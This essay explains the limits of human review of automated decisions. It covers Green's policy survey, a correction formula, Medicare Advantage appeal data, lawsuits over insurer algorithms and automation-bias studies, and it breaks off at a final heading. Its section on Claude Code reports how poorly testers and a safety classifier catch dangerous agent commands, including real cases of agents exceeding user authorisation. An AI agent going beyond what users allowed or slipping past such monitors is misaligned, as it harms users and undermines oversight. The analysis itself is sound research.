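# Human review of automated decisions: why overrides correct cases without controlling the risks that produce them

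## Human review, overrides and structural controls: the terms and the argument

An automated decision system is software that makes or recommends decisions about people or actions. Some systems apply fixed rules written by a programmer, while others use machine-learning models, which learn patterns from past data. Welfare offices use these systems to check who is eligible for support, banks use them to decide on loans, and hospitals use them to flag suspicious scans. All of them make mistakes. *Humans in the Loop*, by the American law professors Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), describes how regulators often respond by requiring, or indirectly encouraging, the involvement of a person who can step into an individual decision and change it.

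Critics of human review accept that it helps some people. But they object that the reviewer corrects individual results while the fault that produces them remains, and that everyone involved then acts as if having a reviewer had fixed the fault. This objection has several parts, and some could be true even if others are false.

### The terms, in one invented agency

A hypothetical benefits agency tops up low wages. Every month its software adds up the wages that employers have reported for each claimant, and if the total is well above what the claimant declared, it stops the payment. In March a supermarket chain changes its payroll provider. Both providers report the March wages, so every claimant who works there seems to earn double, and the software stops their payments. An officer who opens one of these files sees two identical entries and can restore the payment.

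The officer's examination of that one file is a case review. If the officer replaces the system's output in that case before the stop takes effect, that is an override. If the claimant has already gone without the money and gets it back on complaint or appeal, that is a reversal. If a claimant really did take a second job in March, an officer who assumes a payroll error and keeps the payment running makes a wrongful override, replacing a correct output with a wrong one.

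The decisions about the supermarket's workers belong to a risk class, meaning all the decisions exposed to the same fault. A decision belongs to the class whether or not anyone complains or the payment stopped. The class therefore includes decisions about a worker with so few hours that the doubled figure raised no alarm, and about everyone at the next firm that changes its provider.

A structural control is a rule, limit or design change that applies to every decision in the class without anyone having to pick out individual cases. For example, the agency could set the software to discard the second of two identical reports. It could also bar the software from stopping a payment based on wage reports alone, or make it halt once the number of stopped payments reaches three times the usual level.

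People, as well as software, can exercise structural controls. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises how EU institutions handle personal data, distinguishes the power to override a system's decisions from "stop-the-line" authority in its list of good practice, *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026). Stop-the-line authority lets an operator pause or halt the entire system on suspicion of a systemic problem, without fear of reprisal. An officer who can only override decisions may restore a thousand payments one by one, whereas stopping the system prevents further losses and leaves only the payments already lost to restore.

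### Before, during and after

The agency might hold every proposed stop until an officer signs it. This puts a human in the loop, meaning that a person must act before each decision takes effect. Or the software might stop payments by itself overnight while an officer watches a screen and steps in where something looks odd, which puts a human on the loop. In a third arrangement, nobody reviews a stop until a claimant finds the account empty and appeals. These arrangements differ most in who picks the cases for review. The officer in the loop gets every proposed stop, the officer at the screen picks out the stops that look odd, and the appeals officer gets only the cases of claimants who complain.

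Writers use "human in the loop" differently. Crootof and colleagues define it as anyone involved in "a single, particular decision" made with an algorithm, which includes many people whom others would place on the loop, as well as people who have no real power to change anything. They chose this definition because it matches how lawmakers think, though they consider that way of thinking misleading. A law that addresses only the last step leaves out the people who selected the training data, framed the question the system answers and set its thresholds. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds a human over the loop, who sets objectives and reviews aggregate performance. One such person can cover a great many decisions but learns of individual harm late.

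*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) makes a more useful distinction here, between real-time and systemic oversight. In real-time oversight, a person halts or corrects single outputs, as when a radiologist corrects an AI-written report on one patient. In systemic oversight, a person looks at many outputs together and then retrains or redesigns the system, or changes the way people work with it. A radiologist who notices a pattern can report it to the people responsible for the system. Much of the argument below depends on whether anyone makes that report and whether anyone acts on it.

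A signature does not show that a review took place. An officer who signs three hundred stops in a morning without opening a file still formally counts as a human in the loop. Meaningful human involvement is the legal and policy standard that distinguishes real review from this kind of formal signature.

### The argument and its premises

The critics' argument has four premises:

1. Errors come in classes with a shared cause.
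2. An override acts on one decision.
3. The class changes only if someone carries the information back and alters the system.
4. Organisations, lawmakers and courts nevertheless accept the possibility of override as a reason to deploy a system or to keep it running.

If all four hold, override can stand in for control without supplying it.

An override, by definition, acts on one decision. If an officer restores a payment and then phones the software team, the call is separate from the override, and only the call can help the other claimants.

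The claim that the class changes only if someone alters the system is also close to a conceptual truth. Software that adds two wage reports together in March will do the same in April. But a class can shrink without any repair if employers stop changing payroll providers. An agency can also build a channel that routinely feeds corrections into the system, as the EDPS checklist suggests doing with feedback from the people affected. Somebody still has to build the channel, but after that nobody needs to transfer each correction by hand. How often organisations do any of this is a question of fact.

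Many errors come in classes, but some do not. A fixed rule treats identical inputs identically, so a wrong rule produces an error for everyone who meets its conditions. Machine-learning systems can have similar weak spots. The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) gives the example of IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended unsafe or incorrect cancer treatments in a number of cases, with particular concern over rare cancers and unusual patients for which its training had not prepared it. But if a clerk mistypes one claimant's income, the error affects only that claimant. An override fully corrects it, so the critics' argument does not apply.

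The premise that people accept override as a reason to deploy most needs evidence, because it concerns what institutions do and why. Watson provides some evidence, since according to the EDPS its providers relied on oncologists to catch its mistakes, but many oncologists lacked the time to challenge the system or did not understand it well enough to do so. The EDPS also objects more generally to treating oversight as a safety net that justifies using defective algorithms. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) gives a milder case in its study of algorithm registers, where public bodies describe the software they use. The register entry for Avola, a tool for benefits caseworkers, states that the tool decides nothing automatically and that the caseworker has the final say, which the study calls "a comforting but shaky reassurance". The entry shows a public body offering review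 as reassurance, but not that Avola's caseworkers miss errors or that the body would have dropped the tool without their review.

A single clear case would establish the conclusion that override *can* substitute for control. Critics usually want to claim that it typically does. To support that claim they need evidence, not just definitions, to show how often organisations trace a correction back to its cause and how often the promise of review leads them to deploy a system they would otherwise have held back.

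### Two different criticisms

People who distrust human review tend to combine two criticisms, that reviewers miss errors and that even a perfect reviewer leaves the cause of the errors in place.

Critics argue that reviewers miss errors because of both psychology and working conditions. Some reviewers show automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output, or its failure to flag a problem, without checking it enough. Others would check but have only forty seconds per file. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, use the phrase "fictional human oversight" for arrangements in which the reviewer cannot in practice judge independently, but the organisation treats the reviewer's formal presence as evidence of control. To improve the review itself, they propose minimum time for safety-critical cases, access to the primary evidence, and authority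 to change the outcome. They also propose thresholds at which the organisation withdraws the system, which are a structural control.

Now suppose the officers catch every error. The payroll fault still produces 400 wrong stops each month, as one employer after another changes provider, and the officers correct them all. The harm depends on when the officers see the cases. If they learn of them on appeal, 400 households a month go without money for a while, however good the officers are. The EDPS makes the same point about systems that pick out people for arrest and search, where officers may release wrongly identified suspects after a proper human assessment, but only after arresting them.

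If a perfect officer reviewed every proposed stop before it took effect, nobody would wrongly lose a payment, and the criticism would be much weaker. The agency would still be paying staff to correct a fault it could remove, and one round of staff cuts would let wrongful stops take effect. That is a real weakness, but a smaller one than critics often imply, which is why the debate depends so much on the failings of actual reviewers.

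The two criticisms call for different remedies. Better training and lighter caseloads help officers notice doubled wages but do not correct the calculation that doubles them. Correcting the calculation protects claimants even when an officer is inattentive. Under the EDPS checklist, a system's design is deficient if it needs frequent human intervention to work correctly or to avoid harm, and the organisation should keep it out of production until it has properly mitigated the risks. The checklist gives no figure for "frequent", and the principle is easier to apply to a payroll fault than to decisions in which officers are supposed to weigh circumstances that no rule could list.

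### Green's survey of 41 policies

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) is the fullest early statement of the case against relying on review. Ben Green of the University of Michigan collected 41 documents that gave official mandates or guidance on how people should oversee algorithms in government: 23 laws and bills, eight pieces of policy guidance and ten documents about two controversial applications in the United States. Those applications were risk assessments in criminal justice and a tool that helps child welfare staff in Allegheny County decide which families to investigate. Green found the documents by searching for recent laws and bills on AI and privacy, following leads in the academic literature and the news, and gathering material on the two American applications. Green then coded the documents inductively, drawing the categories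 from the reading, and identified three types based on the principle each document stressed most.

| Type of policy | Documents | What they ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on "solely" automated decisions | 20, all laws or bills | A ban, or special protections, where no person takes part |
| Human discretion | 14, ten of them about the American tools | A person who stays free to depart from the algorithm |
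| "Meaningful" input | 7, five of them guidance | A person whose involvement is more than a token |

The best-known limit on "solely" automated decisions is Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which many later laws imitate. Twelve of the laws and bills in this group also let people ask for human intervention after an automated decision. The documents that emphasise human discretion often read like a defence of a particular product. For instance, Allegheny County's human services department responds to the worry that its tool decides everything by stressing that supervisors have full discretion over which calls to screen in. The group that requires "meaningful" human involvement is based on the observation that some involvement is a sham. Green finds no precise definition of "meaningful" in any of these documents, but finds three recurring requirements: the reviewer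 must have the competence and authority to disagree, must understand how the algorithm works, and must weigh all the relevant information instead of relying on the output.

The counts cover only the documents Green collected, which are not a complete set. Green included ten of the 41 documents because two applications had become notorious, and several of the laws were only bills. Crootof and colleagues add that some of the policies concern people on the loop rather than in the loop. None of this weakens the typology much, because the wording within each group is very uniform.

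Green finds two flaws. The first is that people mostly cannot do what the policies require. Green bases this on experiments and field studies of people working with algorithms, but acknowledges exceptions, such as an evaluation in Allegheny County in which staff overrode many of the tool's errors.

The second flaw is that the policies make faulty algorithms look acceptable. They give lawmakers and the public a false sense of security and shift responsibility from the leaders who chose the system to the staff who operate it. Green's best example is *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 case about COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again within two years. The Wisconsin Supreme Court knew of the doubts about the tool but allowed judges to consult it in sentencing if they also used their own discretion. It then upheld the sentence because the trial court would have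 imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that this reasoning is circular, because a score that may never change a sentence is useless, and if it does change sentences, the judge's discretion has not made it more accurate. *Loomis* is strong evidence that institutions accept override as a reason to permit a system, because the court made discretion a condition of using the tool.

Green says that the false security follows from the reviewers' failures, which links the two criticisms again. Green later partly separates them by imagining an ideal overseer who follows every accurate output and overrides every inaccurate or biased one. Green grants that this person would prevent the harms of inaccuracy and bias, but not the harms of systems that are unjust even when accurate, such as those that expand surveillance. Those harms would become harder to oppose, because the agency could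 point to review that works. Unlike the objection about the payroll fault, this one concerns whether the agency should use software to stop payments at all, and an officer can't settle that by restoring a payment. For faults like the payroll one, Green says that an algorithm needing a great many overrides should be improved, and abandoned if that fails. Green therefore proposes "institutional oversight", under which an agency must justify a system in public and win approval for it before the first case reaches an officer.

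## How much of a risk class case review can correct

Green would have an agency justify its system before the first case, but many agencies already have one running. What they need to know is how many of its wrong decisions their reviewers put right. For review to correct a wrong decision, the decision must reach a reviewer, the reviewer must notice the error and change the decision, and the change must come in time to help. The share of wrong decisions that review corrects is the product of four chances:

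*share of wrong decisions corrected = chance of reaching a reviewer × chance of being noticed × chance of being changed × chance that the change comes in time*

Each chance applies only to the decisions that got through the previous stage. For example, the chance that a reviewer notices an error applies only to the wrong decisions the reviewer sees. The product of these chances can't be higher than the lowest one.

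### A worked example

Suppose the invented benefits agency makes 100,000 decisions a year and 5,000 of them are wrong. One in five of the wrong decisions, or 1,000, reaches an officer. The officers notice the error in half of these, or 500. They change 80% of those, or 400, and leave the rest because they lack the authority or fear a reprimand. Nine in ten of the changes, or 360, come before the claimant has suffered a loss. Review therefore corrects 7.2% of the wrong decisions in time (0.2 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9). The other 4,640 are corrected too late or not at all.

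The figures are invented, including the 0.5 for noticing, although researchers have tried to measure that rate. But they help show which changes would correct the most errors. If training led the officers to notice every wrong decision they reviewed and change it without delay, they would correct 1,000, because the other 4,000 never reach them. If the agency instead sent them every decision and they worked as well as before, they would correct 1,800. But they probably wouldn't work as well with a far larger caseload.

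Now suppose that double-counted wages cause 60% of the errors. If the agency sets its software to discard duplicate wage reports, it prevents 3,000 wrong decisions, more than eight times the 360 that officers correct. If the number of cases is the same next year, the change prevents another 3,000, while the officers have to review cases again to correct another 360.

This comparison depends heavily on the 60% figure. Removing a cause prevents more errors than review corrects only if that cause produces more than 7.2% of the errors. If an agency's errors are mostly one-off slips, like the mistyped income, it has no such cause to remove. A repair can also introduce new errors, for example if the software discards a genuine second wage report as a duplicate.

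Review introduces errors too. Officers sometimes make wrongful overrides, and the agency has to subtract these from the corrections:

*net errors removed = wrong decisions corrected − correct decisions made wrong*

If one in five of the agency's 95,000 correct decisions reaches an officer, the officers see 19,000 correct decisions alongside the 1,000 wrong ones. Wrongly overriding 1% of the correct ones creates 190 new errors and cuts the net gain from 360 to 170. At 2%, the officers create 380 errors, more than the 360 they correct. Appeals carry less of this risk, since people seldom appeal decisions in their favor. The net gain counts all errors equally, though wrongly stopping a poor household's income may do much more harm than wrongly paying it for another month.

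### Medicare Advantage denials in 2024

American health insurance provides real figures for part of the formula. Medicare is the federal insurance programme for people aged 65 and over and some younger disabled people. More than half of its beneficiaries are in Medicare Advantage, the version that private insurers run. Nearly all Medicare Advantage members need prior authorisation for some services, meaning the insurer must agree in advance to cover the care.

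*Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), by the health policy research organisation KFF, analyses figures that these insurers report to the government. The insurers fully or partly denied 4.1 million requests that year, or 7.7% of the total. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials, and the insurers fully or partly overturned 80.7% of those they reconsidered. Multiplying the three numbers gives about 380,000 full or partial reversals, or 9% of denials, which means the other 3.7 million denials stood.

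These figures show how much of a large body of decisions an appeal system reaches. They don't measure how often algorithms err, because they cover all denials, whether software or staff made them.

The 9% is a share of all denials, many of which may have been right. The formula uses the share of *wrongful* denials that appeals corrected, which depends on how many of the 3.6 million unappealed denials were wrong. The table shows three possibilities, assuming that every reversal corrected a wrongful denial and that every denial the insurers upheld was right.

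| Assumed share of unappealed denials that were wrong | Wrongful denials left standing | Share of wrongful denials corrected |
|---|---|---|
| 80.7%, the same as among appeals | 2.9 million | 11.5% |
| 20% | 730,000 | 34% |
| None | 0 | 100% |

The published figures are therefore consistent with an appeal system that misses anywhere from none to almost nine in ten wrongful denials. Reviewing a random sample of unappealed denials would narrow that range, but the success rate of appeals can't narrow it alone, because patients and doctors choose which denials to appeal.

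The choice to appeal could bias the figures in either direction. People are more likely to appeal when they have a strong case, which would make the unappealed denials correct more often than the appealed ones. But an appeal takes time, energy and usually a doctor's help. Someone recovering from a stroke may accept a plainly wrong denial because they have nobody to fight it for them.

Patients and doctors appealed 7.5% of denials in 2019 and 11.5% in 2024, and in every year insurers overturned more than eight in ten of the appealed denials. If people had been appealing only their best cases in 2019, the additional appeals should have been weaker and the success rate should have dropped noticeably. It didn't, which makes it hard to believe that nearly all the unappealed denials were right. This is weak evidence, because enrolment grew by half over the period and the mix of patients and services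 may have changed with it.

Comparing insurers gives only weak evidence about whether people appeal their strongest cases first. Members of Kaiser plans appealed just 1.6% of denials in 2024. If those were the strongest cases, a very high share should have succeeded, yet 51% did, the lowest rate among the insurers KFF compared. However, Kaiser is unusual because it generally runs its own hospitals.

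A reversal also doesn't prove that the first decision was wrong. KFF points out that the original request may have lacked the documents needed to justify the service. In that case, both decisions were correct given the file the insurer had at the time. If this explains half of the reversals, appeals corrected only 190,000 wrongful denials. Assuming 20% of the unappealed denials were wrong, the share of wrongful denials corrected then falls from 34% to 21%.

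The distinction matters less for the patient, whose necessary care came late either way, than for the choice of remedy. If missing documents cause most of the reversals, insurers could prevent much of the problem by asking for the document before issuing a denial, and better medical judgment would hardly help.

### Why the 2025 figures are hard to compare

A 2024 federal rule required insurers in several public programmes to post their prior authorization figures for 2025 on their own websites. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) reports that Medicare Advantage insurers denied 12% of standard (non-urgent) requests and overturned 67% of the denials that were appealed. The rates for 2024 were 7.7% and 80.7%, but the difference doesn't show that insurers began to deny more requests or overturn a smaller share of appealed denials.

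The 2024 figures come from counts of requests and appeals across Medicare Advantage. For 2025, insurers had to post only percentages. KFF collected these from the six largest insurers, which cover 69% of enrolment, and weighted them by enrolment. The 67% also leaves out urgent requests, because most insurers did not post results for appeals of those requests.

Weighting by enrolment can change an average substantially. If two insurers have equal membership, and one overturns 90% of 9,000 appealed denials while the other overturns 40% of 1,000, together they overturn 85%, but the average weighted by membership is 65%. Actual insurers' overturn rates differ about as much, with Centene above 90% and Kaiser Permanente at 40%. Enrolment weighting probably also raises the average denial rate, because UnitedHealth, the largest insurer, had few requests per member in 2024 and denied an unusually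 large share of them.

Without the number of appeals, nobody can repeat the 9% calculation for 2025. In July 2026 the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, told insurers that it expects them to include the underlying counts in future. It has proposed requiring the counts but has not yet done so.

### What the inspector general found in 2026

National totals combine very different services. The Office of Inspector General at the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG) looked more closely at care after a hospital stay, using requests that 19 insurers handled in June 2024. Its report *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026) covers skilled nursing facilities, which offer short-term nursing and therapy. A companion report, *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests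 for Long-Term Acute Care*, covers rehabilitation facilities and long-term care hospitals. The last column below is the appeal rate multiplied by the success rate. The other figures come from the two reports and from KFF's summary of them, *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026).

| Type of facility | Requests denied | Denials appealed | Appeals that succeeded | Denials reversed |
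|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled nursing | 12% | 18% | 95% | 17% |
| Inpatient rehabilitation | 54% | 31% | 43% | 13% |
| Long-term care hospital | 65% | 36% | 36% | 13% |

Appeals of nursing facility denials succeeded more than twice as often as other appeals, but they reversed only a slightly larger share of denials because people appealed these denials less often. An insurer that cites a 95% success rate as evidence that appeals are a working safeguard leaves out the 82% of denials that no one appealed.

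HHS OIG concludes from the 95% figure that insurers initially denied some people medically necessary care, which is hard to dispute. It also raises concerns about the denials that nobody appealed. Those concerns are reasonable but can't be quantified, for the same reason as in the national figures.

The insurers object to both. AHIP, their trade association, replied that the inspector general had not separated denials over paperwork from denials on medical grounds, and that providers often win appeals by supplying information missing from the original request, as Connole reported. KFF suggests that insurers may also concede appeals to protect their plans' star ratings, the government's public scores for quality. If a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds its own denial, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer, and losing there hurts the plan's rating. An insurer that expects few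 appeals may find it cheaper to concede them. That would make the success rate a poor measure of error, but patients who did not appeal would still have their denials.

Some patterns in the nursing-facility data suggest common causes that individual appeals would not reveal. Insurers and their contractors denied 40% of requests from people who already lived in nursing homes, compared with 11% of requests from everyone else. Denial rates ranged from 0.4% at one insurer to 23% at another. naviHealth, a contractor that UnitedHealth owns, processed half of all requests and denied 14% of them, compared with 11% where insurers did the work themselves. Insurers overturned 97% of the naviHealth denials that patients appealed. *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials*, from the trade outlet Becker's, reports that UnitedHealth overturned 99.7% of its appealed denials for these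 facilities. Differences between patients might explain part of these patterns, and HHS OIG recommended that CMS find out whether they do, collect data on individual requests, and address the problems in the first reviews. CMS neither accepted nor rejected the recommendations.

Time is the remaining factor in the formula. KFF reports that an initial denial delayed the requested care by five to six days on average. Many patients owe a daily charge while they wait in hospital, so a successful appeal may not undo the whole loss.

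### The lawsuits over nH Predict and PxDx

None of these figures measures the performance of an algorithm. Patients have sued UnitedHealth and Cigna over the alleged use of algorithms to deny claims, but neither case has reached trial, and most of the widely repeated numbers are allegations.

The UnitedHealth case concerns nH Predict, a naviHealth program that estimates how many days of care a patient will need after a hospital stay. The program compares the patient with a database of about six million others, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* by Wendell Potter (2026), a critic of the insurance industry. The lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old who broke a leg and an ankle and received about 19 days of covered rehabilitation. The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth used nH Predict to deny care, although its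 plan documents promised that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. UnitedHealth denies this. A spokesperson told Becker’s that the tool is a guide for providers and families and that coverage decisions follow Medicare's criteria and the terms of the plan (*Judge denies UnitedHealth’s bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*).

The 90% error rate that news stories and social media posts often attribute to nH Predict comes from the complaint, according to Potter. There, it is the share of *appealed* denials that were reversed. The plaintiffs also allege that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. If both numbers are right, appeals helped fewer than two in every thousand patients, and the 90% describes a very small, self-selected group. It could be close to the true error rate or far above it. The alleged appeal rate is also much lower than the 18% that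 HHS OIG found, but HHS OIG counted denials of admission, whereas Lokken's coverage ended partway through a stay.

Potter also describes internal naviHealth documents that set a 2023 target of keeping patients' stays within 1% of the projected number of days, with possible discipline for staff who missed it. This bears on the third factor in the formula, because an employee who sees that a patient needs another week may still not grant it if doing so counts against them.

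In February 2025 the judge allowed the breach of contract claims to proceed, as Clough (2025) reported in *UnitedHealth Can't Escape All Claims In AI Denial Suit*, but dismissed several others because federal law overrides them. The ruling did not decide whether the allegations were true. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) leaves open whether nH Predict makes coverage decisions, describing this as an argument for later in the case. It requires UnitedHealth to hand over documents on how the tool works, whether the company designed it to replace doctors' decisions, and the pay, evaluation and discipline of the staff who make care recommendations. UnitedHealth may withhold the source code and data.

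The order also cites a 2024 Senate staff report, which says UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled once it began using naviHealth and nH Predict. The timing fits the plaintiffs' account, but UnitedHealth brought in the contractor and the software together, so the increase alone can't show which of them was responsible. The high denial rates for rehabilitation facilities and long-term care hospitals don't count against the software either, because UnitedHealth gave evidence that naviHealth does not use nH Predict for those facilities, and the plaintiffs had no evidence to the contrary.

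In their *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026), the plaintiffs seek more than the cost of refused care, arguing that members overpaid for their insurance because a plan that substitutes software for the promised review is worth less than its price. This would measure the loss across the whole membership instead of one denial at a time. UnitedHealth wants to answer that courts may not second-guess prices filed with a regulator, but the plaintiffs say it raised that defence too late. Under the court’s *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), the plaintiffs have until 31 December 2026 to ask permission to sue on behalf of everyone affected, and the case should be ready for trial in December 2027.

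In the Cigna case, by contrast, a doctor formally approves each denial. Rucker, Miller and Armstrong (2023), in *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims*, cited internal documents and former executives in reporting that company doctors rejected claims without opening the patients' files. "We literally click and submit," one former Cigna doctor told them. The plaintiffs allege that a system called PxDx picks out treatments that do not match set criteria, and that doctors then deny payment in batches. They say that Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 requests in two months of 2022, at an average of 1.2 seconds each, which would come to about 100 hours of review. If the allegation is true, a reviewer handled every one of those denials but had almost no chance of noticing an error.

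In March 2025 the judge let part of the suit proceed. According to Bloomberg Law's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court’s Go-Ahead* (2025), the judge dismissed the claims that Cigna had wrongly denied benefits, because the plaintiffs had not alleged enough facts, but allowed them to refile. Only two plaintiffs remained by August 2026, after the *Stipulation of Dismissal of Plaintiff Abdulhussein Abbas* (2026) removed another. In their *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), the two sides said Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. They proposed that the plaintiffs file for class status by 29 October, with the last briefs on it due in March 2027. A second suit over PxDx is under way in Connecticut.

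The 2025 ruling's one finding of fact went against the plaintiffs. In its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California found no genuine dispute that the claims of three of the six plaintiffs never went through PxDx. A Cigna medical officer had sworn that every PxDx denial produces a separate letter and that no such letters existed for these three. The plaintiffs alleged that Cigna routinely hides the system's role but offered no evidence of it. A fourth plaintiff, Randall Rentsch, received a letter indicating that PxDx had reviewed the claims, but said that only the ProPublica article by Rucker and colleagues revealed that Cigna was using the algorithm in this way.

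## Whether reviewers notice wrong decisions

The worked example assumed that officers notice half of the wrong decisions they see. Studies of real reviewers have produced rates far above and far below that. In one experiment, people checking an AI coding tool caught about one in seven planted dangers. In an American hospital network, radiologists working with AI found 99% of the blood clots in patients' lungs, including hundreds that the software had missed. The radiologists could examine the scan for themselves, whereas the people checking the coding tool had to judge a command on a screen, often after dozens of harmless ones.

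### Errors of omission and commission

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes two types of error that automation bias leads to. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it, as when the benefits agency's software overlooks a real overpayment and the officer watching the screen lets it pass. In a commission error, a person acts on a wrong recommendation and ignores information that contradicts it, as when the software proposes to stop a payment and the officer agrees despite two identical wage entries in the file. If an agency shows officers only the proposed stops, they avoid omission errors only because nobody looks at the other files.

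In an early study, *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick (1999) gave people a simulated flight task. Some had a very reliable but imperfect computer that monitored the instruments and recommended actions. People without the computer did better at monitoring. Those with it missed events that it failed to announce, and followed its wrong recommendations even when their training and other, fully accurate instruments contradicted it. The correct readings were available to them, so access to the evidence doesn't ensure that reviewers use it.

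Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey's (2010) research review, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, attributed these errors to how people divide their attention. Someone with several tasks pays less attention to the one that the machine seems to be handling. They concluded that the bias affects experts as well as beginners, and that training and instructions do not prevent it. Training may fail because paying less attention is often a reasonable choice while the machine works.

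Recent studies of medical images suggest that experience helps reviewers notice wrong suggestions, though how much varies. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms. Each came with a suggested rating, supposedly from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%.

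In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for bulging arteries in brain scans. On scans where the AI raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers gave a clean result in 63% of readings without the AI and 23% with it, while very experienced readers gave a clean result in 63% of readings either way. Each group contributed only 30 readings of these scans, which is too few to show that experts are immune to the AI's false alarms.

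Both of those experiments mainly show people accepting a wrong suggestion. Omission errors are harder to notice because nothing on the screen prompts anyone to look again. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) describes a test with 60 mammograms, including 14 on which the AI had missed something. On those 14, radiologists who worked without the AI had 32% higher sensitivity (the share of cancers they found) than those who used it.

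### Anthropic's study of permission prompts

AI coding agents write and run software on a user's behalf, and many ask the user for permission before they run a command, sometimes hundreds of times a day. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment on how well people handle these requests. Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent, and auto mode replaces most of the requests with an automated classifier that blocks actions it flags as dangerous.

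A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers to work on coding tasks in a test environment. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did no harm, because only the displayed text had changed. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour the vendor was measuring. They rejected 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

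Anthropic also gives the number of commands that only one of them caught, from which the rest of this table follows.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught only six of the 116 commands that got past the classifier, or about 5%. Adding their review to the classifier would have raised the total number of commands caught from 937 to 943. People might pay more attention if the classifier had already removed most of the prompts, but the experiment didn't test that.

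Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Fatigue and habit are plausible causes. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, participants said their attention slipped the longer they used the tools. They approved familiar prompts without much thought, and when in a hurry they sometimes didn't review the action at all. However, Anthropic doesn't say whether the dangerous command appeared at a random point in the session. If it didn't, the testers who had already answered 50 prompts may have been hastier from the start.

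When almost every prompt is harmless, users who approve without reading save time and rarely see anything go wrong, which encourages the habit. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. That doesn't prove they are inattentive, since most of the commands probably are safe, but Anthropic contrasts the 3% of prompts they reject with the 39% of plans they reject when Claude presents a whole plan for approval.

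The contrast shows that users are willing to disagree with the software, but not that they are better at spotting danger in a plan, because they may reject a safe plan for being slow or for solving the wrong problem. Still, a plan gives them more to judge, since they can compare the agent's proposed actions with what they wanted.

A command may tell the user very little about what it will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of problems with AI agents and users' files, and finds that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 31 reports, the prompt showed the command but not what it would do to the files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains. Reading the prompt more carefully wouldn't help, because it doesn't show that code. In 80 reports, the actions went ahead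 without individual approval, which some users choose to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in these results. It sells Claude Code, published the experiment to justify a new default, and says that business customers who use auto mode complete about 25% more code changes. The test could also be biased in either direction. The testers had no project of their own at risk, which may have made them careless, but they knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful. Anthropic gives no false-alarm rates for this experiment. Without them, readers can't judge how useful the classifier is, because one that blocked every command would have caught all 1,053 dangerous ones.

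Anthropic's earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, does give a false-alarm rate. The classifier blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by agents that Anthropic employees were using. But it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user authorised. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. The user is the best judge of what they agreed to, and Anthropic said that the classifier should not replace careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure. In a test that Anthropic commissioned from Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, the classifier's miss rate was 7%.

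Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of the flagged sessions in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because an AI model graded the harm and the users who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

Reviewers did much better in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), where participants in the group with ordinary human approval stopped about 60% of the actions that went beyond the agent's task. The two studies can't be compared directly, because these participants each saw seven such actions while Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command, and the kinds of action differed. Still, the gap is too large to treat 13.6% as the general rate at which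 people notice errors.

### The heart-sound trial

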